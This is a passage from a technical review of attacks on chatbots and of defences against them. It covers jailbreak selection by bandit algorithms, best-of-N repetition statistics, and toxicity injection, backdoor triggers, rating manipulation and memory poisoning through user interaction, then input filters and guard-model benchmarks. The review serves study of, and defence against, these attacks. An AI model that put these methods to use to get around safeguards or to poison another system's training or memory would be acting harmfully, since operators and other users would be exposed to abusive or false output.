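A simpler method would be to try every jailbreak on the same small sample of requests and keep the best. With 9,036 queries, each jailbreak would get 129 trials. Shukla and colleagues object that an unlucky order of requests could mislead this method. They selected an order to make it fail, and it chose a jailbreak that later worked only 5.1% of the time, while Thompson sampling reached 67.2% on the same order. If the requests came in random order, 129 trials would be enough to estimate each success rate to within about nine percentage points and avoid such a bad choice. The more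 elaborate algorithms therefore probably help an ordinary attacker less than this comparison suggests.

The exploration seems necessary. When the algorithms had to learn during the test instead of exploring beforehand, success rates fell markedly for those that received only one result per request. Another algorithm kept its performance, but it needed the results of all 70 jailbreaks on every request, or about 87,000 queries in total.

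An outsider can explore on a stand-in model and query the victim only for the final tries. Shukla and colleagues did this with three sizes of Google's Gemma 3. One of the algorithms succeeded 87% of the time against the version with 27 billion weights after exploring on the 12-billion version, and 82% after exploring on the 4-billion version, compared with 89% after exploring on the victim itself.

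The attack was less successful in a small trial on Grok, a commercial chatbot. After exploration on Llama 3.1-8B, it succeeded 21% of the time, though the rate varied considerably with the settings and the time of day. That is less than half the average rate at which the open models complied without any jailbreak, so the 97% should not be read as an estimate for commercial services. All of these results concern forbidden assistance, not toxic speech.

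### Repeating the attempt

Chatbots usually choose each token partly at random, so the same message can get a refusal once and an answer the next time. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B with no jailbreak, and none succeeded on a single try. When they sent each request 100 times, their language-model judge found at least one harmful answer to half of the requests. Searching the replies for stock refusal phrases instead put the share at 100%, which is clearly too high because some of the replies were incoherent. One researcher's informal reading put it at about 42%.

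If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 10%, ten attempts have a 65% chance of at least one success. This formula is right for a single request with a known p, but researchers often have only an average over many requests. Some requests may succeed half the time and others almost never. The easy requests succeed early, so later attempts go mostly to the hard ones.

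The Beta distribution is a convenient way to describe this variation. It has two parameters, a and b, and its density at p is proportional to

pᵃ⁻¹ (1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹

Its mean is a / (a + b). A small a puts many requests close to zero. To find the share of requests that still fail after n attempts, one averages (1 − p)ⁿ over this distribution. The extra factor only turns b into b + n, and the average works out as a product:

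failure after n attempts = b/(a + b) × (b + 1)/(a + b + 1) × … × (b + n − 1)/(a + b + n − 1)

Each factor is the chance that the next attempt fails, given that all the earlier ones did. With a = 0.5 and b = 4.5, the mean success rate is 10%, so the first attempt fails with probability 4.5/5, or 90%. After ten failures, the next attempt fails with probability 14.5/15, so the chance of success has dropped from 10% to 3.3%. It drops because the requests that have failed ten times are mostly the hard ones, not because any request has become harder.

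Multiplying the first ten factors gives 0.547, so about 45% of requests have succeeded after ten attempts instead of 65%. The gap persists over many more attempts.

| Attempts per request | Same 10% chance for every request | Chances vary, mean 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 41% | 32% |
| 10 | 65% | 45% |
| 20 | 88% | 58% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 80% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 93% |

For large n, the product is close to a constant times n⁻ᵃ, a power law. When a is 0.5, the attacker needs four times as many attempts to halve the failure rate. If every request had the same 10% chance of success per attempt, about every seven additional attempts would halve it.

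*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains why researchers see power laws in such data even though the failure rate of any single request falls exponentially. After many attempts, the only requests left are those with success rates close to zero, so the combined curve depends on them. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (2026) derives both shapes from one theoretical model, in which failure follows a power law when the push towards unsafe replies is weak and falls exponentially when it is strong. The paper reports good qualitative agreement with tests on four commercial models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5.

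The same arithmetic fits the attack by Du and colleagues on GPT-4o, which succeeded on 25.0% of requests in one attempt and 61.5% within ten. A Beta distribution with a = 0.38 and b = 1.14 reproduces both figures and predicts about 84% success within 100 attempts. Two parameters can match almost any two numbers, so the fit does not test the model, but it shows how much variation between requests would explain the shortfall.

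The variation matters less to an attacker who will accept any toxic reply, because they can switch messages instead of persisting with a hard one. If they pick a new message at random from the same distribution each time, every attempt has the mean success chance of 10%, and at least one of ten attempts succeeds 65% of the time. An attacker who needs the answer to one particular forbidden question cannot switch, and succeeds within ten attempts 45% of the time on average.

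Against a victim whose replies involve no randomness, such as BlenderBot in the 2022 tests, repetition adds nothing and only new messages help.

### Predicting many attempts from a few

Companies and safety testers want to estimate the risk from thousands of attempts without running them all. They underestimate it if they measure each request's success rate, p, in a small test and put it into 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, the chance of at least one success in n attempts. For example, a request with a true success rate of 0.5% has a 61% chance of failing 100 times in a row. Its measured rate would then be zero, and the formula would give it no chance of ever succeeding, although its true chance of succeeding within 1,000 attempts is over 99%.

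Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, fit a Beta distribution to the results for all requests together. They then extend the measured curve with

failure after N attempts = failure after n attempts × (n/N)ᵃ

The tests covered three attacks on Llama 3.1-8B and GPT-4.1 mini, using 159 harmful requests and two judges. The approach used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate within 1,000 attempts, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the obvious method. It also worked over shorter ranges. In one case, it used ten attempts per request to predict a 93.05% success rate within 50 attempts, and the measured rate was 93.3%.

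Their results also show why the success rate at a single number of attempts is not enough to rank attacks. Against GPT-4.1 mini, one attack did worse than another on the first attempt but overtook it within 15. After 1,000 attempts, it had succeeded on 92.6% of requests, compared with 75.2% for the other. Feng and colleagues' formula implies that risk rises more slowly when a is small, because failure then falls more slowly, although they write that it rises quickly.

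These predictions are more useful to a tester than to an outsider. Ten attempts on each of 159 requests come to 1,590 queries, and 100 attempts come to 15,900. In three of the combinations tested, succeeding on 95% of requests took between 223 and 484 attempts per request.

Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) had fitted the same kind of distribution a few months earlier in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*. They found that a common alternative, fitting a straight line to the results on logarithmic axes, often predicted success rates above 100%. One reason is that the points come from the same attempts, so they are not independent. They also made more attempts on the hardest requests, because the success rate after many attempts depends on those. This helped on artificial data, but on real data they could not easily separate its benefit from that of the better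 fit.

A Beta distribution gives every request a nonzero chance of success, so the predicted success rate approaches 100% as attempts increase. If the victim would never answer some requests, the real curve levels off below 100%. A test of ordinary size cannot distinguish the two cases. Even with 10,000 attempts per request, Kazdan and colleagues could not measure success rates below about one in 10,000.

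Their method also assumes that every attempt at a request has the same chance of success, regardless of earlier attempts. They give the twenty-query attack of Chao and colleagues as an example that violates this assumption, because each message depends on earlier replies. ToxicChat's conversations violate it too. For such attacks, researchers have to measure directly how the chance of success grows with the number of queries.

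### Matching the tries and counting the calls

If repetition alone can raise a success rate from 0% to 50%, an attack that makes many attempts may look more effective than it is. Nguyen and colleagues therefore recommend giving the unaltered request as many tries as the attack, with the same settings. If an attack may use five replies per request, researchers should also send the plain request five times and attribute only the difference between the two results to the attack.

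In their own main comparison, the small version of the twenty-query attack reached 34% on Vicuna using up to nine replies, while plain requests reached 24% with one try each. Nine plain tries might have closed much of that gap. However, matching the number of tries is only useful if the victim's replies vary. Shukla and colleagues made their models always choose the most probable token, so repeating a question would have produced the same answer each time. Their five-try result is better compared with five jailbreaks picked at random, and they report that learning beat random choice there too.

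Changing the number of replies allowed per request can also reverse the ranking of two attacks. On Vicuna, Nguyen and colleagues compared a fixed-template attack with one that repeatedly rewrites the request. The template succeeded on 32% of requests with one reply each, and the rewriting attack on 64% with up to 25. When both could use at most five replies, the template succeeded on 66% and the rewriting attack on 16%. This change also cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of replies may not explain the whole reversal.

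An attack may call several models, so counting replies is not enough either. Nguyen and colleagues ask researchers to report separately the calls made to the victim, to generate messages, and to the judge, along with failed calls and retries. For an outsider, calls to the victim matter most, since the other models can run on the attacker's own computer.

The table applies this to the attacks above. For ToxicChat, the preparation column counts the five-turn conversations that supplied its opening sentences.

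| Attack | Queries while preparing | Queries to the victim per attempt or request | Other calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat, open world | 2,500 to a stand-in | 5 per conversation | ToxicChat writes four messages |
| Twenty-query attack, as run by Nguyen and colleagues | None | Up to 9 per request | One model revises messages, another judges replies |
| Bandit attack, exploring on the victim | 9,036 to the victim | 1 to 5 per request | A judge scores every exploration reply |
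| Bandit attack, exploring on a stand-in | 9,036 to the stand-in | 1 to 5 per request | A judge scores every exploration reply |
| Plain request, repeated | None | 100 per request | A judge scores the replies |

In the rewriting attack, the victim model also rewrote the requests and checked whether its own answers were refusals. The limit of 25 queries covers only the answers. If each round also needs one call to rewrite the request and one to check the reply, an attacker who sent every call through the victim's public interface would need up to about 75 queries per request.

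## Attacks on chatbots that learn from their users

The attacks described so far leave the chatbot unchanged. However, some operators retrain a chatbot on its past conversations, adjust it using users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, or give it a memory that it consults later. An attacker who has only the public interface can then influence what the chatbot tells other people, and the person harmed may have asked something harmless.

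### The retraining cycle

The best-known case is Tay, which began posting abuse within hours of its release in 2016. Weeks, Cheruvu and colleagues (2023), in *A First Look at Toxicity Injection Attacks on Open-domain Chatbots*, attribute this to users who fed it toxic messages, which it learned from. They add that the incident revealed little about how such learning makes a model toxic. How many messages it took is also unclear.

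The researchers therefore built a retraining cycle in the laboratory:

1. The chatbot talks to its users, and the operator keeps the conversations.
2. The operator pairs each user message with the three turns before it.
3. The operator trains the chatbot to produce the user's message as a reply to those turns.
4. The updated chatbot goes back into service, and the cycle starts again.

Training leaves out the chatbot's own messages so that the chatbot does not reinforce its own mistakes. It learns to talk like its users, so an abusive user gives it examples of abuse. If an insult follows a polite exchange about the weather in the training data, the chatbot becomes more likely to insult people who talk about the weather. The attack can succeed even if the chatbot says nothing toxic during it.

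Weeks and colleagues tested two small chatbots. They made the first, DD-BART, by training a general language model with 140 million weights on everyday dialogues. The second was a version of BlenderBot with 400 million weights, which its makers had fine-tuned on conversations that showed empathy and other desirable traits. Other chatbots played the ordinary users. Each tested chatbot had 24,000 ten-turn conversations, which gave 120,000 training pairs, and each training run used a random half of them.

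An automated attacker posed as a user and sent abusive messages in 1% to 40% of the conversations. The table shows how often the retrained chatbots gave toxic replies when another chatbot, trained on toxic Reddit comments, wrote the abuse.

| Conversations with abuse | DD-BART, non-toxic message | DD-BART, toxic message | BlenderBot, non-toxic message | BlenderBot, toxic message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
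| 0% | 0.00% | 0.64% | 0.04% | 0.58% |
| 1% | 0.12% | 9.58% | 0.20% | 4.64% |
| 10% | 3.42% | 37.80% | 2.66% | 24.38% |
| 30% | 21.98% | 60.52% | 7.60% | 40.06% |
| 40% | 35.40% | 66.54% | 8.70% | 42.88% |

An attacker who controls 1% of the conversations a chatbot learns from hardly affects users who write politely. The effect on users who write toxic messages is much larger, but this was a harsh test, because the toxic messages came from Reddit exchanges in which a real person had replied with abuse. The true rates of toxic replies were probably higher than measured, because the classifier that scored the replies missed about a third of toxic text and raised few false alarms.

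BlenderBot's greater resistance may come from its more careful training, as the researchers suspect, but the two chatbots also differ in size and design.

### Abuse on cue

An attacker can also try to make the chatbot toxic only when a message contains a particular word. Security researchers call this a backdoor and the word a trigger. Anyone who uses the word may get an abusive reply, while an operator who tests the chatbot with ordinary messages will notice little wrong.

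With the attacker in 10% of conversations, DD-BART gave toxic replies to 74.82% of non-toxic messages that contained the trigger and to 1.30% of those that did not. With the attacker in 1% of conversations, the trigger had almost no effect. Under the same attack, BlenderBot gave toxic replies to at most about 8% of messages containing the trigger, whatever the attacker's share of conversations. When the attacker's insults resembled one another, that rate rose to 70.58% with the attacker in 10% of conversations and 99.50% at 30%, while the rate without the trigger stayed below 1%. However, repetitive insults are easier for an operator to find in the training data.

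These results depend on the chatbot imitating its users. Weeks and colleagues note that ChatGPT also learns from conversations, but an operator can use conversations without training the model to copy what users say. The table above is therefore poor evidence about current assistants.

### Rewarding the wrong reply

An attacker cannot write the chatbot's replies but can use ratings to influence which ones the operator encourages. *FDI* (2024) described attacks on code-writing systems through user feedback. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an ordinary user could teach a language model false facts using only messages and ratings.

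Training on ratings compares the new model with the old one. For a message x and a reply y, it uses the quantity

r = ln (P_new(y | x) / P_old(y | x))

and pushes r up for replies that users liked and down for those they disliked. The attacker has to get the model to give the false reply some of the time, then rate it up and rate the correct reply down.

The main tests used Zephyr-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, and 2,000 rated replies, 200 of them from the attacker. Before the attack, the model chose a false statement about an invented animal in 5% of multiple-choice questions, and afterwards in up to 65%. For false financial news, the rate rose from 34% to 80.7%.

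The effect was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. In most of these tests, it went back to its earlier knowledge. Even when the attacker supplied 5,000 of the 10,000 ratings, the model repeated the false facts in only 16% of answers. Insecure code was an exception, appearing in 60% of open-ended solutions after 200 malicious ratings. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it already does than to teach it something new.

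The researchers say the attack also works with a second training method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), but the figures are only 11% for multiple choice and 5% for open questions. All the training took place in the laboratory. They tested GPT-5 only to see whether it would produce the reply an attacker wanted to reward.

None of these tests tried to reinforce toxic speech, which would probably be harder because the attacker first needs toxic replies to reward. At the lowest success rate in the 2022 open-world tests, 3.27% per query, collecting 100 toxic replies would take about 3,000 queries. It would take many more with an assistant that rarely gives such replies.

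### Planting a record in memory

An attacker can affect other users through a chatbot's memory, without any retraining. An AI agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks, may keep records of past requests and how it handled them. When a new request arrives, the agent looks up similar records and adds them to the model's input as examples. If users share a memory, a bad record from one user can affect another as soon as the agent stores it.

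Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, studied agents with a memory shared across users. The attacker only sends messages and reads the replies, but the messages lead the agent to write misleading records to that memory. The records are meant to make the agent confuse two things, such as two patients, drugs or products, when another user mentions one of them.

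For each pair, the attacker used 10 or 15 requests and sent each in several versions, roughly 60 to 90 messages in total. On average, the agent produced the intended false reasoning for 98.2% of the attacker's requests and later made the intended mistake for 76.8% of other users' requests. The rate for other users' requests ranged from 57.0% for an agent that looked up patients' records to 98.9% for a shopping agent based on GPT-4o.

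Ordinary use sometimes weakened the attack. In a smaller test, raising the number of harmless requests from 25 to 100 cut the attack's success rate on patients' records from 68.9% to 31.1%, but the rate stayed above 80% on drugs and shopping.

Separate memories for each user would prevent this kind of attack unless the attacker took over someone's account. Dong and colleagues cite ChatGPT's "Improve the model for everyone" setting as an example of shared memory, but the name suggests that the setting concerns training, so it is weak evidence that commercial assistants use one user's memories in another's conversation.

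When GPT-4o screened the messages using instructions written for this attack, it caught 131 of 135 malicious requests about patients' records but none of the 135 sent to the shopping agent. With general instructions, it caught 123 of the 135 about patients' records but also flagged 34 of 50 harmless requests.

*InjecMEM* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reduced the attack to a single interaction. Afterward, the agent gave an output the attacker had chosen when someone asked about a related topic. The attacker did not need permission to read or edit the memory. But if each user has a separate memory, the interaction has to be stored in the intended victim's memory.

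### Few messages, but a long wait

An attacker who only wanted a toxic reply from the 2022 chatbots had a 90% chance of getting one within 70 queries, even at the lowest open-world rate, and could see immediately whether a query had worked. The table shows what the attacks in this section require.

| Attack | Access | Interactions | Where it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tay | Public messages on Twitter | Unknown | Live service |
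| Weeks and colleagues | Conversations that the operator uses for training | 240 conversations at 1%, 7,200 at 30% | Laboratory |
| Hillel and colleagues | Messages and ratings | About 100 ratings for a measurable effect | Laboratory |
| Dong and colleagues | Messages to an agent with shared memory | About 60 to 90 messages per pair | Laboratory |
| Tian and colleagues | A conversation that enters the agent's memory | 1 | Tests on several memory systems |

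Some of these budgets are small, but one successful attack can affect many people. The attacker who relies on retraining also has to wait for the next update, and usually cannot tell whether the operator selected any of the malicious conversations. Suppose that the operator uses a share s of all conversations and a filter removes a share d of the malicious ones. To get N of them into the training data, the attacker needs on average

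n = N / (s × (1 − d))

To get 100 malicious examples into the training data, an attacker needs 100 conversations if the operator trains on every conversation without filtering. If the operator samples one conversation in a hundred and its filter removes 90% of the malicious ones, the attacker needs 100,000.

The value of N for a large service is uncertain because it depends on whether the attacker needs a fixed share of the training data or a fixed number of examples. Needing a fixed share would make a popular chatbot hard to influence, since 1% of ten million conversations is 100,000. If a fixed number is enough, popularity offers little protection. Hillel and colleagues found that the number mattered more than the share. In their multiple-choice tests on financial news, 100 malicious ratings mixed with 10,000 ordinary ones still had a 73% success rate. They suggest that ordinary ratings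 concern other subjects and so do not cancel the attacker's. Weeks and colleagues kept the size of the training set fixed, so their results cannot show whether the number or the share matters for toxic speech.

### Filtering conversations before retraining

The operator can run a toxicity classifier over the conversations and remove the toxic examples before training. Weeks and colleagues tested this on DD-BART with the attacker in 30% of conversations. They also tested two other defenses. One filters both the training data and the chatbot's replies. The other labels training examples as toxic or clean and later asks the model for clean replies. The last two columns show the results when the attacker disguised the abuse to mislead toxicity classifiers.

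| Defence | Plain abuse, non-toxic message | Plain abuse, toxic message | Disguised abuse, non-toxic message | Disguised abuse, toxic message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.98% | 60.52% | 18.74% | 56.80% |
| Filter on training data | 0.00% | 5.86% | 8.00% | 36.72% |
| Perspective on training data | 0.04% | 10.86% | 6.04% | 31.00% |
| Filter on training data and replies | 0.00% | 5.42% | 1.70% | 18.24% |
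| Labels in training data | 0.08% | 6.62% | 7.26% | 33.52% |

The figures for plain abuse probably overstate how well the researchers' own filter works, because the same classifier cleaned the training data and scored the replies. Any kind of abuse it missed in the training data could also go uncounted in the replies.

Filtering stopped the plain backdoor almost completely, because removing most of the examples breaks the link between the trigger and the abuse. When the attacker disguised the abuse, DD-BART still gave toxic replies to 46.56% of messages containing the trigger after the operator filtered the training data, and to 13.38% when the filter also checked replies. Disguise helped much less against BlenderBot, which gave toxic replies to 2.78% of such messages after the training data was filtered.

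Some of the same researchers later argued that removal alone is not enough. In *Optimus* (2025), Cheruvu, Kanchi and colleagues replace each flagged reply with a safe one and train the chatbot on the result. They then use DPO to make the safe reply more likely and the toxic one less likely. When they repeated the disguised attack, DD-BART gave toxic replies to 54.78% of toxic messages without a defence, 18.08% with the older double filter and 0.64% with the new method. For the backdoor, the rate of toxic replies fell from 62.18% to 0.04%.

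They also tested Llama 2-7B-Chat, a model with refusal training, after fine-tuning it on data in which 30% of the examples were offensive. It gave toxic replies to 50.8% of toxic messages. Removing the examples that their best classifier flagged lowered this only to 28.2%, while the full method lowered it to 1.2% or less. Even without a defence, the model almost never gave toxic replies to non-toxic messages, so this test does not show a danger to people who ask harmless questions.

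The method still needs a classifier that detects enough of the abuse. In another test on Llama, Cheruvu and colleagues made the classifier miss 85% of replies that agreed with a toxic statement, the most common kind of toxicity in that dataset. The chatbot then gave toxic replies 46% of the time, compared with 13.1% when the training data contained no toxic examples. This result is a serious exception to the paper's claim that the method works even with extremely biased classifiers.

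### Judging the user as well as the message

A single borderline message reveals little about its sender, but ten may reveal a pattern. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, tested this idea on a safety classifier that learns from users' own labels. In one of their methods, the score of a message x is

score(x) = α f(x) + (1 − α) g

where f(x) measures how well the user's label agrees with a model's prediction, g is the average agreement for the same user's other messages, and α sets the balance. With α at 0.5, a doubtful message with f = 0.5 gets 0.70 if the user's average is 0.9 but only 0.35 if it is 0.2. The operator then drops messages with low scores.

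In the main test, half of the users were trolls who gave the wrong label 80% of the time. Ordinary training produced an error rate of 31%. Removing suspicious messages one by one lowered it to 19%, and removing both suspicious users and suspicious messages lowered it to 12%. When all users were honest, this combined method raised the error rate from 4% to 5%.

The label-checking method failed against trolls who sent only subtly unsafe messages and labelled them all safe, with an error rate of 28% compared with 21% for ordinary training. Presumably the model that checked the labels had already learned from too many of these trolls. Conversations without labels pose a similar problem, because an operator who trains on them treats every message as acceptable unless something marks it as bad.

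Ju and colleagues also examined 527 messages from the public deployment of BlenderBot 3, a later version of the chatbot. Crowdworkers rated 31% of users' messages as poor, and 42% of those (about 13% of the total) as rude or inappropriate. Judging each user as a whole improved the detection of trolls here too, and *BlenderBot 3* (2022) described a plan to filter the chatbot's future training data this way.

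Limiting how much each account can contribute also forces an attacker to use more accounts. If the operator uses at most five ratings per account, 100 malicious ratings require 20 accounts. That would stop most individuals but not the networks of thousands of accounts that Anthropic has described.

*Learning to love diligent trolls* (2023) points out that coordinated accounts can also defeat methods that compare each user with the majority. Its proposed alternative recovered accurate labels even when most users were trolls, as long as the trolls were consistent with one another. It did less well when most users were trolls who answered at random, presumably because random labels, unlike reliably wrong ones, carry no information.

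## Filters on the user's message

An operator can use an input filter to protect the version of a chatbot people are using now, whereas cleaning the training data protects later versions. The filter checks the user's message, sometimes together with earlier ones in the conversation. It runs before the chatbot writes its reply, so it can't check the reply.

Checking the user's message before the chatbot replies takes little time. *RealGuard* (2026) compares several guard models, which are language models that classify messages or replies as harmful or harmless. Most of those that return only a verdict took about 30 to 75 milliseconds per check. If the filter blocks a message, the operator saves the cost of generating a reply. The chatbot also never produces the forbidden text, so no one can read part of it before a later filter reacts.

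A flagged message gives the operator information about the user as well, and enough flags can lead to a ban.

### What a tone filter can remove

A tone filter, such as Perspective, scores the wording of a message for insults, hatred or threats. The forum measurement by Si and colleagues can be used to calculate how much such a filter could achieve. Assume the filter blocks every message Perspective scores as toxic and passes everything else, so it always agrees with the study's labels. The table shows the results of applying this filter to the 4chan posts that the researchers sent to their two chatbots.

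| | BlenderBot-small | TwitterBot |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic query, toxic reply | 3.17% | 4.30% |
| Toxic query, non-toxic reply | 24.98% | 23.87% |
| Non-toxic query, toxic reply | 5.21% | 2.68% |
| Non-toxic query, non-toxic reply | 66.64% | 69.15% |
| **Share of messages blocked** | 28% | 28% |
| **Share of toxic replies prevented** | 38% | 62% |
| **Share of blocked messages that would have had a non-toxic reply** | 89% | 85% |

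On BlenderBot-small, the filter blocks 3.17% + 24.98%, or about 28% of all messages. It prevents the toxic replies to those messages but not the toxic replies to non-toxic ones, so the share it prevents is

3.17 / (3.17 + 5.21) = 38%

Blocking 28% of messages at random would prevent 28% of the toxic replies, so knowing the tone of every message adds only ten percentage points. Filtering by tone works better on TwitterBot because its replies depended more on the tone of the message.

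The result is similar for the ordinary forum posts that Si and colleagues also used, which came from four Reddit communities on films, humour, politics and world news. The same filter would have prevented 52% to 62% of toxic replies, but 87% to 96% of the messages it blocked would have had a non-toxic reply.

An operator can ask whether this is a good trade. Let q be the chance that a message draws a toxic reply, and suppose that one toxic reply does as much damage as k needless blocks. Blocking the message is worthwhile if

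k > (1 − q) / q

On BlenderBot-small, q was 11.3% for toxic posts and 7.3% for non-toxic ones. Blocking nothing is best if k is below about 8, blocking everything is best if k is above about 13, and the tone filter is best in between. On TwitterBot, the tone filter is best when k is between about 6 and 26. This calculation leaves out other reasons for blocking abuse, such as discouraging the people who send it.

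The filter would probably prevent a smaller share of toxic replies on a real chatbot, because fewer of the messages would be toxic. If t is the share of toxic messages, and q₁ and q₀ are the chances of a toxic reply to toxic and non-toxic messages, the share prevented is

t × q₁ / (t × q₁ + (1 − t) × q₀)

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) found in *ToxicChat* that about 7% of the messages people sent to a public chatbot were toxic. If t were 7.1% and the reply rates stayed the same, the filter would prevent only about 11% of toxic replies on BlenderBot-small and 24% on TwitterBot. These figures are rough because people labelled most of the doubtful messages in *ToxicChat*, while Perspective labelled the forum posts.

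An attacker does better than these averages because they choose what to send. The non-toxic-to-toxic rate counts only queries that the filter passes, so the filter would not change ToxicBuddy's open-world rates of 3.27% to 8.27%.

Lowering the cutoff would catch some of these queries, but perhaps not the ones that draw the most toxic replies. Si and colleagues took the non-toxic posts that had drawn toxic replies from BlenderBot-small and grouped them by meaning. The groups with the least toxic posts tended to have the most toxic replies. A lower cutoff would catch those groups last, after blocking many more harmless messages.

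### Filters that look for intent

A tone filter gives two equally polite messages similar scores, even if one of them reliably makes the chatbot respond abusively. To tell them apart, a filter needs information other than tone.

An intent filter learns from examples of forbidden requests, including politely worded ones. It can flag a courteous request for help with a crime because the request itself breaks the rules. A reply-predicting filter learns which messages lead a particular chatbot to misbehave. The operator sends the chatbot many messages, records which ones draw a toxic reply, and trains a classifier to estimate

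P(toxic reply | message)

This is ToxicBuddy's preparation turned to defence, and the operator has no query limit to worry about.

Either an intent filter or a reply-predicting filter could catch a jailbreak, because a jailbreak contains a forbidden request. A pointed question about politics contains no such request, so an intent filter is working correctly when it lets the question through, and only a reply-predicting filter could justifiably block it.

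Even that filter would block many queries needlessly. The basic ToxicBuddy attack succeeded on DialoGPT with 8.27% of its queries, so if the operator blocked every query of this sort, more than nine in ten of them would not have led to a successful attack. BlenderBot-small is sensitive to small changes in wording, which would make it even harder to predict which queries will succeed, and the filter might need new training data for a new version of the chatbot.

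Lin and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that filters need examples of what people really ask chatbots. Their dataset, ToxicChat (unrelated to the attacking chatbot of the same name), contains 10,166 opening messages from a public demonstration of Vicuna, collected in March and April 2023. Four researchers used Perspective to set aside messages that were very unlikely to be toxic, then labelled the rest. They marked 1.75% of all the messages as jailbreaks, meaning attempts to get toxic text from the chatbot with seemingly harmless wording.

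They then compared existing filters with RoBERTa, a small language model they trained on half of the dataset. All the figures come from human-labelled messages in the other half.

| Filter | Precision | Toxic messages caught | Jailbreaks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 90.9% | 2.7% | 1.2% |
| OpenAI moderation, 2023 version | 84.3% | 11.7% | 10.5% |
| RoBERTa trained on Jigsaw's comments | 57.1% | 19.0% | 4.7% |
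| RoBERTa trained on ToxicChat | 75.9% | 68.7% | 83.5% |

The two versions of RoBERTa started from the same model, so the difference between them comes from their training examples. The version trained on online comments learned to recognise how people insult one another, but people phrase requests to a chatbot differently. Training on six older datasets together did not eliminate the difference either.

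The version trained on ToxicChat had an advantage, because its test messages came from the same website and the same two weeks as its training messages. Perspective might have caught more with a lower cutoff, since Lin and colleagues used 0.7 and Si and colleagues used 0.5. Neither is likely to explain a gap of 1.2% to 83.5%.

### How well current guard models do

Most current guard models are intent filters. Their developers often report an F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

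F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A filter's F1 score is 100% only if it catches every harmful message and flags no harmless one. *RealGuard* reports F1 scores on about 7,000 messages from six public datasets, which include both toxic messages and requests for forbidden help. The table shows its results for selected guards.

| Guard model | Harmful messages caught | Accuracy | F1 | Time per check |
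|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3-8B | 63.4% | 86.5% | 68.8% | 29 ms |
| Llama Guard 4-12B | 63.6% | 83.9% | 65.5% | 62 ms |
| WildGuard | 90.5% | 87.4% | 77.8% | 74 ms |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, strict | 94.9% | 85.8% | 76.5% | 64 ms |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, loose | 78.0% | 91.4% | 83.7% | 64 ms |
| GuardReasoner-8B | 89.6% | 88.5% | 81.0% | 792 ms |
| RealGuard-8B | 88.3% | 89.9% | 82.8% | 57 ms |

GuardReasoner takes longer because it writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. RealGuard's developers ran this comparison, and they trained RealGuard partly on examples from ToxicChat, which also supplied about 40% of the test messages. RealGuard's high ranking should therefore count for less than the differences among the other guards.

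The two Qwen3Guard rows show the same model with borderline messages counted as harmful (strict) or harmless (loose). The strict setting misses about 5% of harmful messages, compared with 22% for the loose setting, but it makes more mistakes overall, so it must flag many more harmless messages.

False alarms matter even more in deployment than in a test, because few real messages are forbidden requests. Suppose one message in 1,000 is a forbidden request, and a guard catches 95% of these but also flags 2% of harmless messages. Out of 100,000 messages, it would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 1,998. A single flag would then be poor evidence that a user sent a forbidden request, and an operator who banned users after one flag would mostly ban innocent people.

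Toxic conversation seems to be harder for these guards than plainly dangerous requests. On ToxicChat, F1 scores ranged from 51% for Llama Guard 4 to 83% for Qwen3Guard. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reports average F1 scores of 90.9% and 92.1% for two versions of another guard, but only 83.5% and 84.5% on ToxicChat. Both versions reached 100% on SimpleSafetyTests, but that set contains only plainly harmful requests, so a filter that flagged everything would also get 100%.

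Independent testers have reported high detection rates too. Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026), in *BELLS-O*, tested 33 filtering systems from 17 developers. The best specialised guards and the best general language models both detected 93% to 96% of undisguised harmful requests and statements, and the specialised guards were about five times faster. The test was easy because the researchers left out all borderline messages.

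On known jailbreaks, however, general models had a higher median detection rate than specialised guards on three of four datasets and flagged fewer harmless messages. But closed frontier models cost 10 to 100 times as much to run as specialised guards. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (2025), which reports an earlier round of the project, found general models consistently better than five commercial filters. In the newer results, that advantage is mostly limited to jailbreaks.

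A guard may also score well on a public dataset because it has already seen the messages in training. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guards on 1,300 published messages and 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard-8B classified 91.0% of the published messages correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones.

Part of this drop comes from the mix of messages, since the published set included about 500 harmless messages and the new set only ten. But even if Qwen3Guard classified every harmless published message correctly, it must have caught about 85% of the harmful ones. The remaining difference of roughly 50 points is too large to be due to chance. The new messages may have been harder, so the test does not prove that the guard had memorised the old ones. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had a gap of only 6.5 points, although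 it sometimes answered a harmful request instead of classifying it.

*GuardNet* (2026) reports a more extreme case. A widely used detector had a perfect F1 score on a benchmark that overlapped with public data but scored zero on 200 unseen messages, which the paper attributes to memorisation. However, the detector is meant to find prompt injection, and the unseen messages were plain requests, half of them harmful. It may have failed mostly because recognising harmful requests is a different task.

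All these tests use fixed sets of messages, whereas an attacker can keep looking for one that passes. Anyone can download most of these guards, so an attacker who knows which guard an operator uses can test messages on their own copy without querying the deployed chatbot. A 95% detection rate on a benchmark therefore doesn't measure the chance of stopping a prepared attack.

### An audit of input-side defences

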